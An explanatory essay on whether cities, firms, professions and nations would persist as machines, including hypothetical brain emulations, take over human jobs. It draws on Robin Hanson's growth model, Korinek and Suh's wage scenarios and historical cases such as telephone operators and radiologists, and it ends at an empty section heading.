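# Gradual and Abrupt Transitions from a Human to a Machine Economy

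## What it means for machines to take over human roles

Machines have been taking over human work for several centuries, and since the middle of the twentieth century computers have controlled a growing number of those machines. People still earn most of the money paid for work. If machines keep improving until they do nearly every job better than a person, almost all of that money could go to the owners of machines instead. Economists, computer scientists and futurists disagree about how such an economy would come about and how much of the present one it would keep. Machines might work in the same cities, firms and professions that exist today, or in very different ones.

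The economist Robin Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, compared two possibilities. In the first, machines "fit into the social slots which humans had previously occupied". A social slot, or role, is a position such as clerk, manager, owner or official, defined by what its holder does for others. If machines can hold existing roles, then cities, nations, industries, professions and firms could stay much as they are while machines replace people one job at a time. In the second, machines differ so much from people in cost or productivity that other arrangements work better and replace the old ones. Hanson called this plausible, and he expected more disruption from ordinary software and robots than from machines modelled on human brains. Even if machines fit into existing roles, he expected the industries that raise and train people to give way to industries that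 design, build and maintain machines.

### Measuring dominance by pay

Hanson measures how far machines have taken over by the share of all pay for tasks that goes to machines or their owners, so higher-priced tasks count for more. An economy is machine-dominated when that share is close to 100%. In 2016, people still earned far more in total than robots did.

Weighting tasks by price avoids the problem that tasks have no natural unit. Answering a customer's letter could count as one task or six, but the clerk's wage for the afternoon is a definite sum. The drawback is that the measure depends on prices as well as on who does the work. Machines now do practically all of the world's arithmetic, which clerks once did, but this barely affects the measure because a calculation costs almost nothing. Firms can spend the money they save on things that people still do. Machines could therefore do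 most of the work by volume long before they account for most of what is paid for work. *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (AI Frontiers, 2026) also uses price effects and bottlenecks to argue that automation could benefit workers, but only if it vastly outperforms them.

The division of pay between humans and machines also doesn't determine who is in charge. Hanson uses "dominance" to mean that machines do most of the work and make most of the concrete decisions that require a detailed understanding of the situation. He allows that people might still choose abstract, symbolic and high-level policies. People would have to live on assets such as shares, patents and property, and those without enough assets, insurance or charity could starve.

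Economists more often track the labour share, the fraction of national income that goes to workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses it in scenarios for the years to 2030. The labour share is close to Hanson's measure but not the same, because the income that does not go to workers includes payments that are not for tasks, such as rent on land. A fall in the labour share is therefore only a rough sign that machines are taking over roles.

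### Speed and arrangement are separate questions

"Gradual" can mean that a change is slow, and it can mean that a change leaves most things in place. Hanson's wording joins the two: in his mild scenario the economy evolves gradually, machines displace people slowly, and the institutions stay. But how fast roles change hands is one question, and whether the arrangement of roles survives is another. He himself guessed that machines would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs, and he still thought a large reorganisation plausible. (The guess carries little weight now. He made it before the programs behind today's chatbots existed, from what AI researchers told him informally about progress in their own subfields.)

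Earlier technologies provide an example of each combination.

| | Roles stay arranged much as before | The arrangement itself changes |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Elevators lose their operators, and the buildings run as they did | Businesses adopt electricity and redesign their workflows around it |
| Fast | One city's telephones go over to dial, and the telephone company carries on | Factories wipe out the handloom weavers and their workshops |

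The automatic elevator dates from 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one, according to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*. Very little else about an office building had to change. Electricity was slow for a different reason. Businesses had to redesign warehouses, processes and workflows before they could get its full benefit, and the redesign took decades, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*.

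The handloom weavers had less time. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson (2026), quotes Joel Mokyr and fellow historians as saying that factories "quite rapidly wiped out" weavers with small workshops after 1815. That description is less precise than a yearly count would be. The change in how work was organised is clearer. Skilled people with their own workshops gave way to factories, where the work left for people was simple and gruelling.

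Machines replaced telephone operators quickly in individual American cities but slowly across the country. When a city switched to dial, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators there dropped swiftly and permanently by 50 to 80 percent, according to the Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross ask why AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, took nearly a century to complete the replacement with a technology from the 1880s. They answer that almost every other activity in the business depended on the operators, and automation began only after the company had adapted itself and the new switches to each other. The telephone case therefore belongs in the left-hand column only if one looks at the company from outside, since much had to change within it.

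### What persistence would mean for five institutions

An institution persists if it keeps its basic nature, its boundaries and its relative size while the holders of its roles change. What counts as meeting these conditions varies by institution.

A city persists if work is still concentrated there and it keeps roughly its rank among other cities. It could meet both conditions even if servers replaced the clerks in its offices. If the servers were instead located wherever electricity is cheapest, the city's streets would remain, but it would lose much of its economic reason for being there.

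Changes to a nation show up in its territory, laws, public offices and weight relative to other nations. A tax authority that replaces its inspectors with machines is still a tax authority, but a government that could no longer tax or regulate the firms in its territory would be a different kind of institution, even if all its ministers kept their jobs.

An industry persists if its firms keep selling the same kind of thing and take about the same share of what customers spend. A firm persists if it keeps its place among its rivals and the same boundary between the work it does itself and the work it buys from others. A law firm that replaced its clerks with software could persist, but one that shrank to a brand name and bought all its legal work from a single machine supplier would not.

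Professions are harder to judge, because a profession is a bundle of tasks that one person learns to do together, and those tasks can change while the job title stays the same. Autor and Thompson compare two kinds of clerk whose work seemed equally easy to automate forty years ago. Accounting software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people were qualified for the remaining work, and wages rose by 39 percent while employment fell by 32 percent. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over the complicated tracking and pricing and left the counting and shelving. Many more people could do that work, so employment grew by 175 percent while wages fell by 13 percent. Both job titles survive, but the tasks and relative size of each occupation have changed.

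This limits what one can learn from lists of occupations. Charter's *What history says about the risk of AI automating jobs away* reports that the economist James Bessen examined the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census and found only one, elevator operator, whose disappearance by 2010 he could attribute largely to automation. According to Fox News, another 32 disappeared for lack of demand and five became technologically obsolete. The result is good evidence that machines rarely eliminate an entire occupation, but it does little to show that occupations stay the same.

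An institution can survive the loss of another institution inside it, because the two depend on different things. Feigenbaum and Gross note that telephone operators once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the largest company in the United States for most of the twentieth century. AT&T survived the disappearance of the profession because it could keep selling telephone calls without operators. In the weavers' case, the small workshops and the trade disappeared, while cloth production continued in factories. This can also happen within a single line of work. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) uses a model to show how a top job can survive because its tasks stay bundled together, while the less expert role that used to do the automated task disappears.

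An institution's survival also does not necessarily help the people who worked there. In a companion study, *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that a decade after their city automated, the operators who had held these jobs were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or out of work.

### Substitutes and complements in one job

A machine substitutes for the worker whose role it takes, and complements the workers whose output it makes more valuable. Within a single job it can do both, to different tasks. A hospital radiologist, for example:

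- interprets images;
- oversees imaging examinations;
- reviews orders for scans and adjusts the scanning protocols;
- explains results to other doctors and occasionally to patients;
- teaches junior radiologists and technologists.

In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals, which found that they spent 36 percent of their time on direct image interpretation. If software did all of that at no cost and nothing else about the job changed, each scan would need only 64 percent of the radiologist time it needed before, so one radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many scans. The software would be a substitute for radiologists in interpreting images and a complement to their remaining work, because each hour they worked would produce more completed scans. Whether hospitals would want fewer radiologists depends on demand. If cheaper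 and faster scans led doctors to order over 56 percent more of them, hospitals would need more radiologists than before.

Imaging has grown by that much before. American hospitals swapped film for digital images in the early 2000s, and radiologists got through scans much faster. Imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs over the switch. But the calculation depends heavily on how much of the day radiologists spend interpreting scans, which Watts, writing in the imaging trade press, puts at roughly 67 percent. On that figure, one radiologist could handle about three times as many scans, and demand would have to triple to keep everyone in work. Radiologists who read scans remotely all day are presumably closer to 67 percent than to the earlier figure.

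In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. Ten years later, the number of radiologists is still rising, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026), although about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI medical devices with US clearance are for radiology. Rules are part of the reason. US regulators set a much higher bar for software that works without a physician, and malpractice insurers often cover only readings that a licensed physician has signed, as Mousa explains. When rules reserve a role for a person, the fact that people still do it is little evidence of whether a machine could.

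Complementarity also depends on a job's tasks staying together. Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, argue that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so the cost of splitting a job matters as much as what AI can do. Where splitting costs little, AI takes over a task and the human job narrows, but where it costs a lot, AI assists the person who holds the job. Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Will Automation Lead To Economic Crisis?* (2019) points out that the current division of tasks into jobs suits human workers and would make no sense for automation, so there is no reason to expect that division to last as machines take over work. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) describes how bundles can break apart and tasks regroup into different occupations. In Gans's model, smooth technical progress mostly shifts tasks across existing job boundaries, while standardised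 interfaces between tasks, or a change in the number of jobs that share the work, reorganise jobs in steps.

### The main views

The disagreement over whether present institutions would last has produced roughly four positions:

- Machines could take up existing roles one at a time and leave the institutions around them largely intact, which is the milder of Hanson's two possibilities.
- Computer models of particular human brains, which Hanson calls ems, would fit those roles more easily than other machines and so disturb institutions less when they arrived.
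- Machines could work together so differently from people that new kinds of firm displace the old, an outcome for which Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, give formal conditions.
- Institutions might survive and people still lose their place in them; Autor and Thompson expect an end to the scarcity of labour to strain income distribution, social organisation and democratic stability.

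Views on speed vary independently of these. The main proponents of the slow view are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect transformative effects to take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts their argument with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of a much shorter transition. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) takes the slow view but makes an exception for a sudden break, such as AI systems that build better AI systems. A Carnegie Endowment survey of the debate (2026) notes that some researchers foresee a faster change through "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that could upend work across many sectors. Taken literally, a drop-in worker could fill an existing role without the employer changing anything else, so the change would be very fast and the roles would at first stay the same.

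## The case that institutions could stay while roles change hands

The case for Hanson's milder possibility depends on two claims, neither of which requires the whole process to be slow. The first is that jobs differ so much in the computing power they need that machines take over only a few at a time, even when computers improve very quickly. The second is that institutions are stable enough to absorb changes that arrive a few at a time.

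### Why faster computers did not speed up job losses

Computer prices fell dramatically for seventy years, while automation displaced workers at a fairly steady rate. Hanson (2015), in *How To Survive a Robot Uprising*, infers that jobs vary greatly in the computing power they need and are spread fairly evenly across that range. He was reviewing a book by the software engineer Martin Ford, who had warned that falling hardware prices could displace many jobs quickly if they all needed roughly the same computing power. Hanson saw no particular reason to expect that many jobs would soon become automatable at about the same time.

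Suppose the hardest job needs a trillion times as much computing power as the easiest, and that each of the twelve tenfold steps between them contains the same number of jobs. If computing halves in price every two years, it becomes ten times cheaper in about 6.6 years. Machines would then take over a twelfth of all jobs every 6.6 years, or about 1.25 percent a year, and would need 80 years to take them all. The number of jobs lost each year would stay the same even though computers improved exponentially.

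Tasks do differ by factors of this size. Korinek and Suh (2024) note in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that an arithmetic operation takes a basic computer one step, while the human brain probably uses the equivalent of billions. Walking over uneven ground feels effortless to people but takes a machine a lot of computation. But a job combines many tasks. If nearly every job includes at least one very hard task, whole jobs could differ much less in the computation they require than individual tasks do.

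In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson pictures tasks as a landscape and machine ability as a rising sea. Gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are on high ground, and the shore consists of tasks that people and machines do equally well. The shore moves inland steadily if the land slopes evenly, but once the water reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise floods a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expected a plateau if the cheapest smart machines were copies of human brains. Seventy years of steady displacement are therefore much weaker evidence about the tasks that people still do better than about those machines have already taken over.

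### How institutions absorb small changes

Hanson argues that many features of society are stable arrangements that absorb small disturbances. If an extra sandwich shop opens in a city, for example, one shop may soon close, returning the number to what it was. He also thinks that some of the longest-lasting things are the ways people coordinate, such as living near the same places, speaking the same languages and sharing laws and governments, because these are hard to change.

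Hanson uses these examples to show how difficult it is to influence the distant future, but they also bear on a firm that replaces one clerk with a machine. The firm keeps the same customers, suppliers, contracts and managers, all of which depend on the clerk's work being done in its usual form. A machine that delivers the work in that form is easier to install than one that requires everybody else to change. If each replacement happens this way, the firm could end up with the same departments but no human clerks.

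The argument's weak point is that the replacements all push in the same direction. An extra sandwich shop fails because the city's demand for sandwiches has not changed. But by the time a firm installs its hundredth machine clerk, costs and workforce skills have changed at both the firm and its rivals. Hanson accepts that the world has many possible stable arrangements and that a push can sometimes move it from one to another, though he thinks people are rarely near such a tipping point. Gradual displacement gives an institution time to adjust, but the institution will return to its old form only if that form is still advantageous.

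### A model in which machines take jobs in order

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, turns the picture of varied jobs into a growth model. He places all jobs on a line from 0 to 1. In each job a person has some advantage over a computer, which he calls a: where a is 3, one unit of human labour does as much as three units of computer labour. He orders the jobs so that a rises along the line. Output depends on the jobs as follows:

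ln Y = ln A + β ln K + ρ ∫ ln f(θ) dθ, where f(θ) = a(θ)h(θ) + m(θ)

Y is total output, A is the general level of technology, and K is other capital, such as factories and roads. The weights β and ρ are constants. The work done in job θ is f(θ), which adds human labour h and machine labour m, so each can substitute for the other within a job. Across jobs the model adds logarithms, which makes each job a complement to the others.

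Employers give each job to whichever kind of worker does it more cheaply. That produces a border, b, with machines in every job below it and people in every job above it. The total machine labour M spreads evenly over the machine jobs, which gives M/b to each, and the total human labour H gives H/(1 − b) to each human job. At the border, the two kinds of worker must get the same amount of work done, so M/b = a(b) · H/(1 − b). Rearranged, this is

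M/H = a(b) · b/(1 − b)

If machines do half of all jobs and people are ten times as productive as machines in the job at the border between machine and human work, the economy uses ten units of machine labour for every unit of human labour. If machines did 90 percent of jobs and people had the same advantage at the border, the economy would use ninety units of machine labour for every unit of human labour.

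The human wage is then proportional to the share of jobs people still do, 1 − b, multiplied by output per person. It also equals a(b) times what a unit of machine labour earns, because an employer could hire either a person or a machine for a job at the border.

The first equation shows why wages rise at the beginning. When machines go from 1 percent of jobs to 2 percent, the human share falls only from 99 to 98 percent, and growth in output easily makes up for that. When they go from 98 to 99 percent, the human share halves. The second equation shows what happens towards the end. Machine labour keeps getting cheaper, so wages can hold up only if people have an ever larger advantage in the remaining jobs. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices, which fall 29 percent a year if they halve every two years. If it has no limit and rises steeply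 enough, wages can go on rising. They can also rise if customers keep paying for some services because a human provides them, for instance for the status of being served by a person.

Hanson recounts in IEEE Spectrum that the mass production of cars in the 1920s, which relied largely on machines, raised the pay of machinists and car designers and lowered that of saddle makers and stable hands.

The list of jobs in Hanson's model never changes, and he says he has not considered new kinds of job. Because the model assumes that roles persist, it can show how they might change hands but is not evidence that they would survive.

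### How long the middle of the transition takes

In a worked example, Hanson assumes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th, that computer prices halve every two years, and that output per person grows by 22 percent a year. Under these assumptions, machines go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three quarters in four years.

The two wage equations together imply that a(b)/(1 − b) must grow exactly as fast as output per person divided by the price of computers. Between the two percentiles, a triples and the human share of jobs falls from three quarters to one quarter, so a(b)/(1 − b) grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Over four years, computer prices fall fourfold and output per person grows by a factor of 1.22⁴, or about 2.2, so output per person divided by the price of computers grows by a factor of about 8.9. The crossing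 therefore takes just over four years. Wages fall by about a quarter over that time, because output per person grows by a factor of 2.2 while the human share of jobs falls to a third of its initial level.

A threefold difference is very small for an argument that relies on enormous variation between jobs. Hanson does not calculate the transition time for wider spreads, but the same equation gives it for any spread. The table shows how many years machines would take to go from a quarter of jobs to three quarters if computer prices halve every two years.

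| Human advantage at the 75th percentile, as a multiple of that at the 25th | Output per person grows 22% a year | Output per person grows 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 22 years |
| 1,000,000 | 27 years | 41 years |

Wider variation slows the transition only a little. Each further tenfold increase adds about four years at the higher growth rate and about six at the lower one. Even with a millionfold difference, machines would take over half of all jobs within one long career. The right-hand column is the more cautious guide for wide spreads, since growth of 22 percent a year for 27 years would multiply output per person about 215 times. Any constant rate is a simplification, because growth in the model speeds up as machines take more jobs.

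The times also depend on how quickly machine labour gets cheaper. Halving in cost every two years is a hardware trend, and Hanson notes that the model can represent better software as a human advantage that shrinks over time. If hardware and software together made machine work ten times cheaper every year, the 41 years in the bottom row would become about six and a half. The times could also be too short, because the model assumes that new machines are available as soon as they are worth buying and leaves out the time a firm needs to install them and retrain its staff.

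Machines could take roles one at a time and still take most of them quickly. The Carnegie Endowment survey distinguishes "the patient", who expect displacement over several decades or longer, from "the alarmed", who expect AI to replace much white-collar labour over roughly the next decade. The two groups could agree that machines will fill existing roles and disagree only about how widely jobs are spread and how fast costs fall.

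In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) tries to estimate such a spread for cognitive tasks. He measures difficulty by the computing power needed to train an AI system, counting better algorithms as extra power. His best guess is that a system able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much computing power as one able to do 20 percent of them, measured by economic value, though he finds anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. Human investment alone would close a 10,000-fold gap in about eight years. When he lets AI speed up AI research and allows for the uncertainty in his inputs, his median estimate falls to about three years.

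Training a system is not the same as running it, so this is not quite the spread in Hanson's model. Davidson also says that evidence only weakly informs his guesses about the gap, and he ignores delays in deployment. But his estimate shows how someone can believe tasks vary enormously in difficulty and still expect machines to become capable of all of them within a few years.

### Whether the hardest tasks have a limit

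Whether wages eventually fall in Hanson's model depends on whether the human advantage has a ceiling. Korinek and Suh ask a similar question about tasks, which they rank by the computation a machine needs to perform them. In their model, the frontier of automation moves up this ranking exponentially. Task complexity may be bounded because the human brain is finite. If it is bounded, the frontier eventually passes the hardest task. AI can then do everything people can do, which is how they define artificial general intelligence (AGI), and wages collapse to what a machine would earn for the same work. If complexity is unbounded, some tasks always remain for people, and wages may rise forever.

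Wages can collapse before machines can do everything. In this model, labour stops being scarce once the automated share of tasks exceeds capital's share of capital and labour combined, with both measured in units that do the same amount of work in an automated task. With ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is 10/11 of tasks, or about 91 percent. In one example with these proportions, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80 percent of tasks. Wages alone therefore give almost no warning before they start to fall, when machines do around 83 percent of tasks, and drop by about 85 percent.

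Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

| Scenario | Which tasks machines become able to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | They keep rising, while output grows by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
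| Bout of automation | A large share quickly, with a long tail left over | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the last case, wages recover once the economy has accumulated enough machines and other capital for the tasks that only people can do to become the bottleneck again. Even an endless supply of hard tasks protects wages only if investment keeps up with automation. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages stagnate at the low level in the long run if machines take over more than about 18 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

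The model is less informative about institutions. Its tasks are elementary mental operations, much smaller than the duties in a job description, and Korinek and Suh treat new jobs as new combinations of them. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves defining a goal, drafting, reading the result and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before chatbots existed. The set of elementary tasks could therefore stay fixed while every job in the economy changed. The part most relevant to institutions is the discussion of "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which a society reserves for people even though machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing after full automation becomes technically possible. In that case, courts would keep human judges by choice, regardless of how firms changed.

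### Whether automation changed in kind between 1999 and 2019

If a new kind of automation had begun to spread through the economy, it should have started to affect different jobs from the old kind. *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) looked for this in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two existing measures of vulnerability to automation explained about 15 percent of the variation in automation. The 25 best job features from O*NET, a US database of occupations, explained about 55 percent, and the other measures added little to these.

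The strongest predictor of how automated a job was is whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. Most of the other predictors also made sense in terms of traditional machinery, and the predictors did not change over the two decades. On average, pay and employment did not change in jobs that became more automated. In a May 2025 note added to *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Hanson reports his co-author's finding that five more years of data make little difference.

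The average level of automation did not change significantly either, but this result is less certain. Hanson concedes in *Automation* that the experts' standards may have drifted, in which case automation may have increased greatly. A job rated highly automated in 1999 might have seemed ordinary in 2019.

The jobs themselves did become more suitable for automation, by about a third of a standard deviation. If job scores follow a bell curve, that would move a typical job from the middle of the 1999 ranking to about the 63rd percentile. Hanson (2019), in *Automation As Colonization Wave*, compares this to settlers spreading across a continent, who found land more useful when other people had already settled nearby. When a machine takes over one task, neighbouring tasks tend to become more standardised, their surroundings more controlled and their information more formal, which makes them easier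 to automate. Automation can therefore keep spreading for decades without any new technology. Hanson later agreed with a reader that the spread would be less smooth on an uneven landscape.

The study supports the view that automation was gradual up to 2019, but it provides less evidence about whether institutions persisted. It follows a fixed list of job types, so it could miss changes in how firms combine jobs or where they locate them. The spread of standardised work also means that roles were changing to suit machines while people still held them.

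Scholl and Hanson also suggest that workers have little to fear from a future automation revolution, because past automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. Hanson's own growth model is a good reason to doubt this. In that model, wages rise as automation increases while machines do a small share of jobs, but can fall as it increases further once machines do most of them.

### The forecast of two to four centuries

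Hanson's old forecast that machines would need two to four centuries to do almost all jobs was a simple extrapolation. In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), he guessed that the areas of AI he knew best had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without noticeable acceleration. He asked other experienced researchers about their own subfields and got similar answers. At those rates, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

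He preferred this method because, for five decades, researchers who volunteered public forecasts had put human-level AI about thirty years away, and the earliest of those dates had already passed. He trusted what researchers had seen in their own subfields more than their forecasts for the whole field.

The sample in Hanson's survey was tiny, however. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* puts it at about 15 experts and notes that human-level performance in a few subfields might be enough, or that some important subfields might not exist yet. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one respondent reported acceleration, in the slowest-moving subfield. Extrapolating from the answers to Hanson's survey gives 372 years, while the same method applied to a larger and more systematic survey gives 36.

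AI then advanced faster than forecast. A single large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, can now translate, answer questions and write software, tasks that separate groups of researchers used to work on. Averaging slow progress in separate subfields could not have predicted this. The argument that institutions could persist never depended on the forecast. But under the forecast, institutions had centuries to adapt, and anyone who makes the argument now can't assume they have that long.

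### Why persistence matters to Hanson

Hanson wrote about institutions because he wanted to know how people today can influence a future in which machines do most of the work. The effects of most efforts fade; an inventor can add to the world's knowledge, for example, but someone else might soon have made the same discovery. Savings can grow into a larger share of the future economy, but they serve the saver's purpose only if whoever inherits them spends them as intended. Institutions are a promising target because they last. A constitution written now could still be in force when machines do most of the work if they move into existing roles, but if new arrangements replace the old ones wholesale, much of the effort that went into shaping the old ones is lost.

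The durability of institutions also makes them hard to influence, and Hanson notes that people are rarely in a position to change the things that last longest. Persistence would also preserve the faults of present institutions along with their strengths, so it appeals more to people who expect to improve them than to people who only have to live with them.

He also suggests that people who expect a larger reorganisation could look to today's largest software systems, especially those that spread across many firms, for a reasonable guess at how a machine society would be structured. Such a society might grow out of the parts of the present economy that use computers most. People who want it to have decentralised security could promote decentralised security mechanisms now, and those who fear that a few firms will dominate an industry could try to keep that industry competitive today.

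## How much would change if the machines were copies of human minds

The machines most likely to fit existing roles would be those that behave just like people. Hanson's example is the brain emulation, or em, a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain that behaves as that person would. An em would differ from the original only in what it costs, how fast it runs and how easily its owner can copy it. Ems are hypothetical but useful to consider, because if institutions changed greatly even when the machines had human minds, human-like behaviour would not be enough to preserve those institutions.

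### How far away ems are

In *The Age of Em*, a talk based on his 2016 book of the same name, Hanson compares making an em to moving an old program to a new computer. A programmer can either work out how the program does its job and rewrite it, or write an emulator that makes the new computer behave like the old one and run the program without understanding it. An engineer could likewise emulate a brain without knowing how it thinks. Hanson assumes that ems would be black boxes. Their owners could copy, pause, erase, speed up or slow down an em, but could not edit its memories.

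The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only matches the output. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a friend asked it about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

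Hanson's ems need cheap parallel computers, scans that show how the cells of one particular brain connect, and models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. Computing has come furthest. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that they extrapolated the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and gave each neuron a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections. Even with these simplifications, the model ran at 1/120 of real speed.

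Scanning is further behind. The cost of mapping a neuron in small animals has fallen from about $16,500 in the 1980s to about $100, but mapping a human brain for a billion dollars would require a cost of one cent per neuron. According to the Allen Institute, a global team took seven years to produce a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which it presented in 2025. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres.

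The cell models mostly lack data. Nobody has recorded the activity of every neuron in an adult animal's brain. The record, according to Schons, is half the neurons of a worm for a few minutes. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, adds that most demonstrations keep the connections between neurons fixed. Such a model can't learn or form memories, and it may behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes, so it could not hold a job.

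Work on fruit flies shows the current limit of brain emulation. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems said it had connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the company had not released the part that was new. In September, after researchers released a wiring diagram of a male fly's central nervous system, programmers posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) replies that nobody has uploaded a fly. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement.

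Schons's optimistic guess is that the first human emulation will exist by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, though he says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. Hanson's argument depends on copying particular people, and a generic brain would not come with a lawyer's training or a manager's knowledge of the firm.

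### Why ems would fit existing roles

Hanson expects ems to cause fewer big immediate changes than other machines would, because they could directly take over the roles that people leave. An em copied from a lawyer would remember her cases and know her clients, and courts and colleagues could deal with it much as they had with her.

The same likeness would make people lose their jobs faster. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson explains that people and very different machines can each keep the jobs they do best. Ems would be such close substitutes for people that if they were much better at any jobs, they would probably be better at almost all of them. He thinks the change could happen within five years once it began. His growth model also gives a faster transition if people have the same advantage over machines in every job. Machines would then go from doing a quarter of jobs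 to three quarters in two years, half as long as in his worked example.

Ems might also make a later shift to ordinary machines less abrupt. Hanson compares a direct move from people to ordinary machines with a two-stage path, in which ems replace people and ordinary machines later replace ems. During the em era, engineers would learn to modify em brains, but they would mainly look for changes that made ems more productive in existing jobs and working relationships, so minds and jobs would change together in small steps. As engineers learned to separate useful parts of em brains, they could also build those parts into other software, which would then fit more easily into the em economy. Hanson concludes that the two-stage path would preserve more of today's arrangements than a direct one.

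These steps are small only on an em's timescale. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a person and the em era to last perhaps a year or two, which would give ems one or two thousand years of experience. Few human institutions have lasted that long. Even if each generation of ems changed an arrangement only slightly, it could be unrecognisable to a person after two years.

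### Hanson's forecast, institution by institution

Most of the changes Hanson predicts follow from copying. Skilled people earn high wages because there are few of them. If employers could copy the best worker as often as they liked, pay would fall until it barely covered the cost of running an em. The em population would grow quickly towards trillions, and most ems would be copies of fewer than a thousand very smart, conscientious and productive people.

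Professions would still do the same tasks, but with different workers. An employer could train one emulated mind, or em, and then copy it, so a few main suppliers would dominate each kind of work, as they dominate many product markets today. Choosing an accountant would be like choosing accounting software. The relative sizes of professions would also change. Bet On It's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes a passage from the book in which Hanson expects much smaller differences in wages, so employers who now limit their use of lawyers because they cost more than janitors would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

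Even a plumber's working day would be different. Hanson imagines an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last twenty years. Each day a thousand copies of the plumber do a two-hour job each, for a total of 2,000 hours of work, and only one copy goes on to the next day.

Firms would keep their basic nature, with bosses, teams and deadlines. But managers would usually run faster than their subordinates, which would let them coordinate larger organisations. They could also rescue a late project by speeding up the ems working on it. Employers could copy whole teams for one task and then end or retire them together. A firm's size and its boundary with the labour market would therefore be hard to compare with those of a firm today.

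Ems would crowd into a few tall cities full of hot computer hardware, and people would live elsewhere. Ems would have a reason to live close together because their speed would make communication delays seem longer. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, which would feel like over a minute to an em running a thousand times faster than a person. Work would still be concentrated in cities, but a present city would count as persisting only if it became one of these few.

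Hanson expects em democracies to weight each em's vote by how fast it runs. All the copies of one person would form a clan, which might govern itself and negotiate with other clans over which law applies to disputes between them. Laws, votes and rulers would still exist, but clans would take over part of what nations do now.

Hanson's most extreme forecast is that output will double every month or faster, compared with every fifteen years or so today. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra workers. If factories could make the workers too, the economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes his evidence that some 3D printers can print about half of their own parts in three days, so even if the other half took ten times as long, a printer could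 copy itself in about five weeks.

Hanson also extrapolates from earlier jumps in growth. In his talk, he says that output doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every thousand years among farmers and every fifteen years in the industrial era. The growth rate therefore rose 250-fold in the first jump and 67-fold in the second. A third jump of similar size would bring the doubling time down to between three weeks and three months. Hanson admits that two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from. Growth this fast would rearrange industries, because projects that are slow or far away would rarely be worth the wait.

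In a 2016 essay, Hanson claims that ems would cause fewer big immediate changes, yet he also forecasts trillions of workers in a few new cities soon after ems arrive. These are compatible if the claim only compares ems with other machines, which might do away with bosses, colleagues and firms altogether. But under his forecast, most institutions would lose their present boundaries or relative size, even though they would keep their basic nature. Improving the way firms write contracts today might still influence an em economy, but building up one particular city or profession probably would not.

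### Whether ems could be cheap and fast enough

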